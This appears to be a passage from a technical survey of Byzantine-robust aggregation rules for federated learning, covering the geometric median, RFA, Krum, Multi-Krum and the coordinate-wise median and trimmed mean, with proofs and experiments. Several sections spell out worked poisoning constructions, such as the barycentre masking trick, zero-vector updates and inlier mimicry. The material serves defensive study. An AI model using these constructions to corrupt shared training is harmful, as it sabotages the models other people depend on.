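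The example in the first section had ten clients, eight honest ones with a mean of 1.0 and two attackers who send 100. Since f = 2, five groups of two should be enough. If the groups are (0.7, 1.2), (0.9, 1.1), (0.8, 1.0), (1.0, 100) and (1.3, 100), their means are 0.95, 1.0, 0.9, 50.5 and 50.65, and the geometric median of these means is 1.0. With only two groups of five, the median would be the midpoint of the two group means, which is 20.8, the same as the overall mean without grouping.

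Three clean groups out of five suffice because a minority of points cannot drag the geometric median far from a cluster that contains the majority. Suppose G clean group means lie within a distance r of the true gradient, while the other B group means are arbitrary. Let R be the distance from the true gradient to the geometric median. Moving from the true gradient to the median shortens the distance to each bad mean by at most R, and it lengthens the distance to each clean mean by at least R − 2r. The median has the smallest total distance, so the savings must cover the losses:

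B·R ≥ G·(R − 2r), and therefore R ≤ 2G·r/(G − B).

This bound does not depend on how extreme the bad values are. Since f attackers can spoil at most f groups, G exceeds B whenever k > 2f. In the example, the clean means lie within 0.1 of the true value, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The actual error happens to be zero.

### How many groups

Grouping also lets a single attacker spoil the honest updates in its group. In the example, the attackers are 20% of the clients but contaminate 40% of the groups. However, the clean averages are more accurate than single updates.

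The bound above shows how these effects trade off. Suppose ten of 1,000 clients are malicious and an honest update is typically a distance of 1 from the true gradient. The mean of b honest updates is then typically 1/√b from it.

| Groups | Clients per group | Contaminated groups, at most | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 2.02 |
| 250 | 4 | 4% | 1.04 |
| 50 | 20 | 20% | 0.60 |
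| 25 | 40 | 40% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 50 | 50% | none |

Moderate grouping reduces the bound by a factor of more than three. But if close to half of the clients are attackers, k has to be close to n, so the groups shrink to one client each and the benefit disappears.

The table doesn't account for groups that have no attackers but are still far off because their clients' data happen to be unrepresentative. These groups also count against the majority of accurate groups that the method needs. Chen and colleagues therefore require a margin, k ≥ 2(1 + ε)f for some fixed ε > 0. Because k cannot exceed n, the method tolerates up to n/(2(1 + ε)) attackers, which is just under half the clients when ε is small.

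### Rounds and errors

The main theorem says that after t rounds, with high probability, the distance between the model's weights w_t and the best possible weights w\* satisfies

‖w_t − w\*‖ ≤ (½ + ½√(1 − L²/(4M²)))^t · ‖w₀ − w\*‖ + c·√(dk/N).

Here L and M are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss function, and c is a constant. The first term is what remains of the initial error. In the paper's linear regression example, L and M are both 1 and each round multiplies this term by 0.933, which halves it about every ten rounds. The term falls to the size of the second after a number of rounds proportional to log N, and further training does not improve the guarantee.

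The second term reflects the accuracy of a single group, which has N/k training examples. The server chooses k in proportion to f, so the error is of order √(df/N). Without attackers, the best achievable order is √(d/N). Up to constant factors, four attackers can therefore double the error, and 100 can multiply it by ten. Chen and colleagues suspected that the factor √f came from their proof or algorithm, not from the problem itself. Coordinate-wise rules soon achieved a better dependence on f.

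The difficult part of the proof is handling attacks over many rounds. The weights in round 50 depend on everything the attackers sent in the previous 49, which they chose knowing all the data. They might have steered the model to a point where many honest clients' gradients happen to be misleading. Chen and colleagues rule this out by proving that, with high probability, most groups' gradients are close to the true gradient at every point of the search space simultaneously.

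The guarantee also limits, at least for convex problems, how far an attack like Boiling Frog can move the model over many rounds. If the attackers push the model in the same direction every round, the honest gradients pull it back more strongly as it moves away from the optimum, much as new honest points pulled back the centre in Kloft and Laskov's analysis. In the regression example, the guarantee limits the attackers' accumulated pushes to about 15 times the largest push possible in one round, however long training lasts.

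The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The loss must curve upwards everywhere, which a neural network's loss does not. All clients' data must come from the same distribution, and the server must know f or an upper limit on it. Each group also needs more training examples than the model has weights, by a factor that grows with log(N/k). For the digit recogniser, with its 199,210 weights, that means hundreds of thousands of examples per group. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments that could show how the method performs when these conditions fail.

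### The geometric median without seeing the updates

In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019), Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui applied the geometric median in a more realistic setting. In their method, Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA), clients train for several steps and send whole models, as in Federated Averaging. RFA normally skips the grouping, though Pillutla and colleagues mention it as an option that would improve their theoretical error bound but require more clients per round.

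Their main concern was privacy. Many federated systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum or average of the clients' messages but no individual message. A server cannot sort or compare updates that it cannot see. The geometric median can be approximated by repeated averaging, however, with a method that Weiszfeld devised long before. The server broadcasts a guess z. Each client computes a weight for its own model, equal to its share of the data divided by its distance from z, and the secure protocol returns the weighted average of the models. This average becomes the next guess. (Very small distances count as some minimum ν, to avoid division by zero.)

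In the ten-client example, the estimate starts at the mean of 20.8 and falls to 6.8 after the first pass, 2.5 after the second and 1.4 after the third. It approaches the honest values as the attackers' weights shrink. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five passes usually gave a good approximation, and used three in their experiments. With three passes, RFA needs three times as much communication as Federated Averaging.

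Three passes are not always enough. If the attackers send a million instead of 100, the mean is about 200,000, and three passes starting from there only bring it down to about 3,900. Starting from zero, meaning no change to the model, a single pass gives 1.2. The robustness of an approximate median depends on where the calculation starts. Chen and colleagues had already pointed out that the extra error of an approximate geometric median can grow with the longest input, and proposed first discarding group means above a certain length. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot do this because it cannot inspect individual models.

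The clients also compute their own weights. A malicious client could report an enormous weight and move the result to any value, just as it could with a plain average. Pillutla and colleagues therefore assume that corrupted clients may train on false data or return a false model, but carry out the aggregation steps correctly. This assumption excludes Byzantine clients, which they state no rule built only from secure averages can withstand.

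RFA was tested on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on Shakespeare's plays, with each of 628 roles as a client. In one test, corrupted clients returned models that reversed the sign of the average. RFA converged, while Federated Averaging diverged in every case except the Shakespeare model with 1% corruption, where only about one round in 20 included a corrupted client. In another test, the corrupted clients trained on negative images or reversed text. RFA outperformed averaging on the linear classifier and roughly matched it on the two neural networks.

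The geometric median succeeds against the sign-reversing attack, but that attack targets the mean, so we can't infer how RFA would fare against an attack designed for the geometric median. ANTIDOTE's success has the same limitation, because the chaff it faced was designed for PCA.

### What the reference lists show

Chen and colleagues knowingly took the geometric median from statistics, citing Minsker for its robustness and Feng and colleagues for its earlier use in distributed learning. Their link to distributed computing is less visible in the references. Lili Su, one of the coauthors, is also the Su of Su and Vaidya, yet the paper cites neither that work nor approximate agreement, only a general textbook on distributed algorithms. On the statistics side, Yudong Chen had worked with Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor to develop a robust regression method that Feng and colleagues ran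 on each machine in one of their examples.

| Paper | Robust statistics cited | Agreement research cited | Poisoned anomaly detectors cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Huber, Haldane, Kemperman, Minsker | none | none |
| Blanchard and colleagues, first version | none | Lamport and colleagues, Mendes and Herlihy, Su and Vaidya | none |
| Chen and colleagues | Minsker, Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw | a textbook | none |

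Blanchard and colleagues came to the problem from distributed computing alone. Their rule, Krum, selects the update closest to its neighbours. They compare part of their proof to "the median technique", meaning that a median always lies between honest values, but cite no statistician for it. Their paper appeared in March 2017, about two months before that of Chen and colleagues, who write that they learned of it while preparing their own, so the two groups seem to have started independently. Their literatures soon merged. The 2018 sequel by Su and Xu, *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, cites both Blanchard and colleagues and Feng and colleagues.

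None of the three papers in the table cites ANTIDOTE or any other work on poisoned anomaly detectors. The omission is most striking in the paper by Feng and colleagues, because their first example is robust PCA, which is also ANTIDOTE's central technique. They make PCA robust differently, by dropping the largest products when they calculate how two variables vary together. Pillutla and colleagues trace robust estimation back to Huber and discuss both median-of-means and Byzantine learning, but their survey of related work also omits the anomaly detectors.

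An author may know a work without citing it, so a missing citation does not rule out a direct connection between ANTIDOTE and the later aggregation rules. But their similarity does not require one, because both could have taken the geometric median from the same older work in statistics. On this evidence, researchers borrowed the estimators from statistics and arrived separately at the idea of using them against poisoned training data.

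The attacks had no such common source. By 2009 the anomaly-detection group had shown how an attacker can tailor poisoned data to a particular estimator and spread it over several rounds of retraining. But Feng and colleagues tested random faults, and the papers by Chen and Blanchard at first contained no experiments. Even in 2019, Pillutla and colleagues tried no attack designed to defeat the geometric median.

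## Krum: choosing the update closest to its neighbours

Krum returns the update of a single client, the one closest to its nearest neighbours, whereas the geometric median usually returns a vector that no client has sent. Blanchard and colleagues introduced the rule in a March 2017 preprint and named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.

### Why not the most central update?

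A simpler rule would select the update with the smallest total of squared distances to all the others. As the first section showed, two colluders who send 100 and 12 can make the server select the 12. The reason is an identity that holds for any candidate U:

Σ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n‖U − V̄‖² + Σ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²,

where V̄ is the plain mean of all n updates, also called their barycentre. The last term is the same for every candidate, so the rule simply selects whichever update is nearest to the mean, and attackers can put the mean wherever they like. With f attackers, f − 1 send remote vectors that drag the mean away from the honest updates, and the last one sends the exact point where the mean ends up. To find this point it averages the other n − 1 updates, because adding a value equal to the average leaves the average unchanged. In the example, the other nine values sum to 108, and 108/9 = 12.

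This is masking. The 12 is 11 units from the honest mean, while the honest values are all within 0.3 of it. But the remote 100 adds 7,744 to the 12's total and at least 9,741 to every honest client's, so the 12 has a total of 8,712, while the lowest total among the honest clients is 9,857.

This attack needs two malicious clients, one to send 100 and one to send 12. Without the 12, the rule selects an honest update, although it selects 1.3, the one closest to the attacker's 100.

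The trick works only with squared distances. The preprint's introduction describes the rejected rule with plain distances, but these give the 12 a total of 176 and an honest 1.0 only 111.2, so the rule would prefer the honest update. The update that minimises the sum of plain distances is the *medoid*, in effect a geometric median that has to be one of the inputs, and remote vectors cannot drag it arbitrarily far as long as most clients are honest. In *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, a patent application for Krum, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) use squared distances in the corresponding passage and list the medoid among the variants they want to protect.

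The preprint also considers a majority rule. The server would look at every subset of n − f updates and choose the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between its two most distant members. Remote vectors cannot influence this choice, but the number of subsets grows rapidly, from 45 for ten clients and two attackers to about 17 trillion for 100 clients and ten attackers.

### Counting only the nearest neighbours

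Krum keeps the squared distances but ignores remote updates. It works in three steps:

1. For each update Vᵢ, find the n − f − 2 other updates that are closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. This is the score s(i) = Σ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², where j runs over those neighbours only.
3. Return the update with the lowest score. If several clients tie, take the one with the smallest identifier.

With ten clients and f = 2, each score covers six neighbours. If both attackers send 100, the scores are:

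| Update | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (two clients) | 0.19 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.64 |
| 100 (two attackers) | 48,886 |

For an update of 1.0, the six nearest values are the other 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 and either 0.7 or 1.3, so the score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.19. This is the lowest score, so Krum returns 1.0. An attacker at 100 has only one neighbour nearby, and its other five nearest values are honest updates almost 100 units away. The barycentre trick also fails, because an attacker at 12 scores 715, and its partner's 100 is not among any honest client's six nearest values, so the honest scores do not change.

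Attackers must not be able to fill their neighbour lists with one another. If two of five clients were attackers, each list would have 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 entry. Two attackers who sent identical vectors would both score zero, and Krum would almost certainly choose their update, because honest updates practically never coincide exactly. Blanchard and colleagues therefore require n > 2f + 2. Ten clients can then include up to three attackers, whereas the median could withstand four. The tolerated share approaches one half as the number of clients grows. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition could be weaker. It can be relaxed by one client, because their proof allows a malicious winner f malicious neighbours, although there are only f − 1 other attackers.

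The patent application proposes adjusting the length of the neighbour list, and suggests that a designer with strong suspicions might rely on only the closest neighbours, or even a single one. This would weaken the defence against colluders, because with a single neighbour, any two attackers who send the same vector would score zero.

Most of Krum's running time goes into computing distances between all pairs of updates. The preprint gives the running time as O(n²(d + log n)). With 100 clients and the digit recogniser's 199,210 weights, each round requires about a billion squared differences across 4,950 pairs, some 50 times as many operations as averaging needs. A server can handle that, and the running time grows only in proportion to d.

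### A guarantee about direction

Krum's output will rarely be exactly right, so Blanchard and colleagues defined what counts as good enough. Gradient descent makes progress as long as its steps point roughly downhill, and their definition, *(α, f)-Byzantine resilience*, requires this of the average step. Here α is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, not the fraction of attackers f/n.

Suppose the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, the true gradient, while the f malicious updates may be anything and may depend on the honest ones. A rule with output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if two conditions hold:

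- The expected output satisfies ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖ʳ stays below a combination of the corresponding moments of an honest update.

At α = 30 degrees, the expected step must move at least half as far in the direction of g as the true gradient would. The second condition excludes rules whose output is right on average but occasionally enormous.

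The first condition holds if E[F] lies within some distance r < ‖g‖ of g. The angle α then satisfies sin α = r/‖g‖.

### Why a malicious winner cannot be far away

If the winner is honest, there is little to prove, since its expected squared distance to its honest neighbours is at most twice the variance of a single update. (With noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, that variance is dσ².) The harder case is a malicious winner B, which could have any distribution at all. The argument runs as follows:

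1. B won, so its score is no higher than the score of any honest update Vᵢ.
2. At least n − 2f − 2 of B's neighbours are honest, and B's squared distances to them are part of its score. If Vᵢ has a low score, B must therefore be close to these honest updates.
3. The score of Vᵢ might itself include distances to malicious neighbours. But Vᵢ has f + 1 non-neighbours and there are only f attackers, so at least one non-neighbour is honest. Every malicious neighbour of Vᵢ is at least as close to it as that honest update.

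Distances between honest updates therefore bound everything. Adding up all the cases, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the expected output lies within η(n, f)·√d·σ of the true gradient, where

η(n, f) = √(2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2))).

The proof has a gap because it assumes that the average of the winner's honest neighbours has expectation g. Whether an update is a neighbour depends on where it lies, so this average can be biased. The bias is at most √((n − f)/(n − 2f − 2))·√d·σ, so a larger constant is enough to repair the proof. For 20 clients and four attackers, the constant rises from 9.5 to about 10.8.

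### When the gradient is shorter than the noise

The guarantee applies only if η(n, f)·√d·σ is smaller than ‖g‖, the length of the gradient. For n = 20 and f = 4, η is about 9.5. A model with a million coordinates has √d = 1,000, so the gradient would have to be longer than roughly 9,500σ. That is nine or ten times the typical length of the random error in one honest client's update, which is 1,000σ.

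Clients can reduce the noise by computing their gradients on larger batches, but σ falls only with the square root of the batch size. If the true gradient is as long as the noise in a single-example gradient, each client needs at least 92 examples per round. If the true gradient is a tenth as long, each client needs more than 9,000.

Part of this demand is an artefact of the proof, which adds up the worst-case errors of all clients that might be selected instead of weighting each error by the client's chance of being selected. As a result, η grows with the number of clients even when the share of attackers stays the same. It is 36 for 100 clients with 20 attackers, and it would be √(2n) with no attackers. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether a better factor was possible, and in 2023 Allouah and colleagues published a better bound, κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), which depends only on the share of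 attackers. With 20% malicious clients, this bound places Krum's output within about 2.8·√d·σ of the honest average for any n.

No proof could remove the condition entirely, though. Two independent honest updates typically differ by a squared distance of 2dσ², because both contain noise. A client that sends the zero vector contributes no noise, so its squared distance from an honest update is only about dσ² + ‖g‖². If the gradient is shorter than √d·σ, or 1,000σ in the example, zero is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. A single attacker who sends zero then wins the selection, and the model stops moving. (The same geometry lets disguised updates that point the wrong way win Krum's selection.)

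Every successful training run eventually reaches this regime, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum while the sampling noise generally does not. Under the preprint's convergence theorem, the gradient converges to zero with probability one, but the theorem assumes that η·√d·σ is below ‖g‖ at every point of the search space. At a minimum, where g is zero, this would require honest clients to have no noise. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend a weaker reading, in which the model reaches an "almost flat" basin where ‖g‖ ≤ η·√d·σ. Inside the basin, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. With a million coordinates and 20 clients, the basin includes every point where the gradient is shorter than 9,500σ, so a model in the basin could still be far from a good one.

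The theorem limits only the overall length of the error vector, so an attacker might put all of the permitted error into one coordinate. It also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, as Chen and colleagues did for the geometric median.

### Experiments at NIPS

The preprint contained no experiments. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues added some in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the version presented at NIPS that December. They trained models on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. They also called Krum the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent.

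Krum did much better than averaging when a third of the clients were malicious, but much worse when none were. Two of the three reviewers raised this loss of accuracy in NIPS's 2017 reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. One asked whether the loss had any limit. The other voted to reject the paper because it "severely undermines the model accuracy if there is no attack", and argued that averaging would remain competitive at realistic failure rates. That objection has some merit for accidental failures but much less for attacks, because a single attacker can steer an average anywhere.

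Krum's poor showing without attackers has a simple cause. The honest clients computed each gradient on only three examples. With 20 such clients, an average would draw on 60 examples per round, while Krum uses three and discards the other 57. Larger batches help Krum because they make a single update more accurate, and one experiment measured this by reporting the error after 500 rounds for different batch sizes. A reviewer pointed out that this was still early in training. Even with 100 examples per batch, 500 rounds come to 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST. (That count is right for Krum, which uses one client's batch per round, but averaging would have seen many times as many.)

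To recover some of the lost speed, the patent application suggests that in each round the server average all updates with probability p and apply Krum otherwise, with p shrinking as training goes on. But an attacker who sends a false update in every round would control the model whenever the server averaged.

### Averaging the best-scoring updates

*Multi-Krum* is the group's main way to avoid wasting the updates that Krum discards. The server computes the scores as before, then averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 1, it is ordinary Krum. In the ten-client example with m = 8, the server drops both 100s and returns the mean of the eight honest updates.

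The preprint had proposed a slower procedure, which selects one update with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats until it has selected m updates. This multiplies the computation by m and requires n − m > 2f + 2, so with 100 clients and ten attackers, m can be at most 77. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for this procedure. They also mentioned the alternative that became popular, taking the m updates with the best scores at once, but left its resilience as an open question.

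The NIPS experiments used m = n − f, the number of honest clients. One reviewer called this "a strongly omniscient choice", because a server does not know how many clients are malicious, and asked for results with other values of m. The concern is justified, because Multi-Krum can fail when the server underestimates the number of attackers. Suppose the server allows for two attackers among ten clients, but the client with 1.3 has also turned malicious and sends 100. Multi-Krum averages eight updates, but only seven are honest, so it must include a 100 and returns 13.3. Krum still returns 1.0. A smaller m would give Multi-Krum a margin for error but make its result noisier.

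*Supplementary proofs*, the 2019 mathematical appendix to a training system called AggregaThor by Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, claims to prove that Multi-Krum, the popular version, is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient with m = n − f − 2. It argues that if each selected update points into the same cone around the true gradient, so does their average. It also estimates that when nobody attacks, training runs at about √(m/n) of the speed of averaging. With 100 clients and f = 10, that is 94%. The same formula gives 10% for Krum, where m = 1.

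The appendix reuses the 2017 argument, including the step that a selected malicious update scores no higher than any honest update. This is true by definition for Krum, but the appendix applies it to the worst of the m selected updates, which may well score higher than many honest ones. The proof as written is therefore incomplete.

### Bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum

Bareilles and colleagues present their February 2026 paper as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They do not discuss the 2019 appendix, although El Mhamdi is an author of both works. However, they prove a different and more useful property, a finite κ in the sense of (f, κ)-robustness. This property involves no probabilities, so honest clients may have different data. Their score covers n − f − 1 other updates, one more than in the preprint, and the result holds whenever n > 2f.

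Bareilles and colleagues divide each score by n − f, which makes it the average squared distance from an update to itself and its neighbours. An honest client's score cannot exceed its mean squared distance to the honest group, because its neighbours are the updates closest to it. Over all honest clients, these mean squared distances average 2v, where v is the honest updates' mean squared distance from their average. The m updates with the lowest scores therefore have an average score of at most 2v, regardless of which clients sent them.

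A low score in turn keeps an update close to the honest average. Any update together with its neighbours makes a group of n − f, and at least n − 2f of these are honest. Combining the two facts gives, for every m up to n − f,

κ\* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f),

where κ\* is the smallest constant that works for the rule. This is slightly better than the 2023 bound for Krum, with 5.83 in place of 6.

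A second bound accounts for the averaging. At most f of the m selected updates are malicious, so a larger m dilutes their influence. For 100 clients and ten attackers, this bound is better than the first once m reaches 39, and it keeps improving up to m = n − f = 90. Bareilles and colleagues also constructed bad cases for both rules, which give lower bounds on κ\*. The table compares their results with Dhasade and colleagues' constant for the trimmed mean.

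| Rule (n = 100, f = 10) | κ\* is at least | κ\* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |

Practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues cite about a dozen papers to that effect. Their bounds are consistent with this preference but do not prove it, because the ranges for the two rules overlap. For example, Krum's true constant could be 1.2 and Multi-Krum's 2.6.

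Krum does badly when honest clients are divided, because it can only return a vector that some client sent. Suppose four honest clients send 1 and another four send 0, while two attackers also send 0. Krum returns 0, although the honest average is 0.5. The squared error equals the honest spread, so κ\* is at least 1 for ten clients. In large groups, κ\* stays near 1 or above however few attackers there are.

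Suppose a server uses Multi-Krum with m = 8, and six honest clients send 0, two honest clients send −1, and two attackers send 0.99. The value 0.99 is slightly closer to the zeros than −1 is, so the attackers get lower scores than the two unusual honest clients. The server therefore averages the six zeros and the two malicious values, and returns about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. This attack combines swamping and inlier mimicry, since the attackers displace two honest clients by sending slightly less unusual values.

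## Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Krum scores each client update as a whole vector. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which instead treat each of the d coordinates as a separate list of n numbers. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values at each end of the list.

Yin and colleagues did not claim either estimator as new. They cite Huber for robust statistics, and they took part of their proof technique from a 2017 paper by Minsker and Strawn on medians of means. One of the four, Yudong Chen, had written the paper on the geometric median of means with Su and Xu. They cite no work on poisoned anomaly detectors. Their contribution was to ask how small the error of a robust method can be, and whether these two rules reach that limit. Accuracy matters because a server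 that ignores its clients and always outputs zero is immune to attack but learns nothing.

### Three sources of error

Let each client hold s training examples, so that there are ns in total. Training runs as in the method of Chen, Su and Xu, except that the server applies a coordinate-wise rule to the individual gradients. If L and M are again the lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss, then after t rounds, with high probability,

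‖w_t − w\*‖ ≤ (1 − L/(L + M))^t · ‖w₀ − w\*‖ + 2Δ/L,

where Δ is a limit on the distance between the combined gradient and the true one. In a linear regression with L = M = 1, each round halves the initial error, whereas the guarantee of Chen, Su and Xu shrinks it by only 7% a round. Like theirs, this guarantee also limits slow drift.

For a model with a single weight, and without constants and logarithms, the bounds on Δ are:

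| Rule | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Median | α/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s |
| Trimmed mean | β/√s + 1/√(ns) |
| Geometric median of group means | √α/√s + 1/√(ns) |
| Lower limit for any rule | α/√s + 1/√(ns) |

The *attack term*, α/√s, comes from the malicious clients. If the gradient on a single example has a standard deviation of 1, an honest client's average over s examples has a standard deviation of 1/√s. Suppose 10% of the clients send enormous values. The median then moves from the middle of the honest values to their 56th percentile, which is 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.14/√s, higher if the honest values follow a bell curve. For small α, the shift is roughly proportional to α.

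The *sampling term*, 1/√(ns), is the ordinary error from having a finite amount of data, and it would remain if every client were honest.

The *skewness term*, 1/s, affects only the median, which differs from the mean when data are skewed. For example, if the gradients on single examples follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, their median is 0.69. Averages over s = 25 examples are more symmetric and have a median of 0.987, which is about 1/(3s) below the mean. Adding clients would not close this gap, because every client's average has the same skewed distribution.

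With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and β = α, the rates come to:

| | 25 examples per client | 2,500 examples per client |
|---|---|---|
| Attack term | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Sampling term | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Skewness term | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Trimmed mean, total | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Median, total | 0.08 | 0.0044 |
| Geometric median of group means, total | 0.083 | 0.0083 |

The median's disadvantage almost disappears when each client has more examples than there are clients. Both coordinate-wise rules also improve on the √α factor in the earlier bound for the geometric median of means.

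Real models have many weights, and the full theorems are less favourable. Without logarithms and constants, they give

- median: Δ of order V · (α/√s + √(d/(ns)) + γ/s)
- trimmed mean: Δ of order (v·d/ε) · (β/√s + 1/√(ns))
- lower limit for any rule: α/√s + √(d/(ns)).

Here γ is the largest skewness in any coordinate, v describes how heavy the tails are in one coordinate, and ε is the margin by which β stays below one half. V is an upper limit on the standard deviation of one example's whole gradient vector. It adds up the variation in all coordinates, so it usually grows like √d. The median's attack term is therefore √d times the lower limit, and the trimmed mean's is d times that limit. For the digit recogniser with 199,210 weights, those factors are 446 and 199,210. Attackers can bias every coordinate a little, and the biases add up. A follow-up, *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack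 in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), concedes that the dependence on d is not optimal and recommends the two rules for their speed, simplicity and good performance in low dimensions.

### What the theorems assume

The median's guarantee holds only if

α + √(d · log(…)/(n(1 − α))) + 0.4748 · γ/√s ≤ ½ − ε.

Each quantity on the left can move the median away from the middle of the honest values, and together they must not move it to the edge. Even if the logarithm were only 1, keeping the square root below one half would take more than 4d honest clients, or almost 800,000 for the digit recogniser. The skewness γ, which Yin and colleagues define as the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, also matters. In one regression example, they prove that γ is at most 480, and with that value each client would need more than 200,000 examples.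 That number is probably so high because the bound on γ is loose, since a bell curve has a γ of about 1.6.

The trimmed mean needs no minimum number of clients but makes a stronger assumption about tails. Yin and colleagues require each coordinate of the gradient to be sub-exponential, which means roughly that the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially with its size. Attackers can make the server trim honest values on one side, and the damage depends on how extreme those values were.

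These assumptions account for the good dependence on α. Suppose each client holds one example, and honest values are 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Their mean is 0.1 and their standard deviation is about 1. A rule that must withstand 1% attackers (α = 0.01) cannot distinguish honest 10s from malicious ones, and if it ignores them all, its error is 0.1, which is √α rather than α. A limit on skewness excludes such distributions when α is small. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if only the covariance is limited, coordinate-wise rules cannot avoid an error of order √(αd), while the best possible order is √α.

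All honest clients must also draw their examples from the same distribution. Otherwise their gradients do not scatter around a common centre, and more data does not bring them together. If 60 of 100 honest clients have gradients centred on 0 and the other 40 have gradients centred on 1, the median approaches 0 as s grows, while the average approaches 0.4.

Yin and colleagues also prove a guarantee without the curvature assumption, though the other conditions still apply. For smooth non-convex losses, such as those of many neural networks, training reaches a model at which the norm of the true gradient is at most √2·Δ.

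### A vector that nobody sent

Suppose three honest clients send updates with two coordinates:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 10 | −1 |
| Client B | −1 | 10 |
| Client C | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −1 | −1 |

The median, (−1, −1), points in exactly the opposite direction to the average, so a small step along it makes the model worse for the three clients taken together. Clients A and B each have a strong reason to raise one weight, but the other two clients outvote each of them on it. No client sent (−1, −1), but that alone is harmless, since no client sent the average either. With three clients and f = 1, the trimmed mean keeps only the middle value in each coordinate, so it gives the same result as the median. The geometric median is about (1.32, 1.32), which points in the same direction as the average.

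If the honest updates scatter symmetrically around a common centre, their coordinate-wise median lies near that centre. This fails when only a few clients have large values in each coordinate and those clients differ from one coordinate to the next. That pattern is likely when clients hold different data, for example when a word appears in only a few users' messages.

### Experiments with flipped labels

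Yin and colleagues tested the rules on the MNIST digits, which they divided at random among the clients. The malicious clients replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and then computed their gradients as instructed. In a separate test, each client trained its own model to completion and the server combined the models once. The malicious client in that test used random labels. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

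| Model | Malicious clients | Average, no attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one round | 1 of 10 | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | not tested |

The two rules recovered most of the lost accuracy, although with the convolutional network the median was still seven points below the unattacked average. Part of that gap may come from the median itself rather than the attack, but the median was not run without attackers, so the two effects can't be separated. The damage to the plain average is surprisingly large, given that averaging in the first experiment amounts to ordinary training on a dataset with 5% of the labels wrong.

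The test is easier than the threat model because the malicious clients followed the protocol on bad data without trying to exploit the aggregation rule, and because the trimming level β equalled the true share of attackers. The experiments also fall far short of the conditions of the theorem for the median. Logistic regression on these images has about 7,850 weights, so the theorem would require more than 31,000 honest clients, and the experiments had 38.

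### When every client is partly corrupted

So far, we have assumed that a client's entire update is either honest or malicious. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) allows different clients to be corrupted in different coordinates. If the updates form a table with one row per client and one column per coordinate, the usual Byzantine model confines the false values to f rows. The paper's *dimensional* model allows up to f false values in each column, in any rows, so every client may be affected.

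Suppose three honest clients all send (1, 1, 1), and an attacker changes one value in each message on its way to the server:

- (−100, 1, 1)
- (1, −100, 1)
- (1, 1, −100)

Each column has only one false value, so the coordinate-wise median is still (1, 1, 1). But Krum has to return one of the received vectors, and they all contain −100. Xie and colleagues use the same construction to prove that no rule that selects a received vector can withstand this model. The geometric median also fails, because the three vectors form an equilateral triangle and their geometric median and average are both at its centre, which has −32.7 in every coordinate.

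The coordinate-wise median tolerates false values as long as they make up less than half of each column. Xie and colleagues show that its expected value lies within √(n − f)·√d·σ of the true gradient. For 20 clients and f = 4, this is 4·√d·σ. Krum's original guarantee gives 9.5·√d·σ for the same case and covers only the usual Byzantine model. The median's bound grows with n because the proof replaces the largest honest deviation with the sum of all honest deviations.

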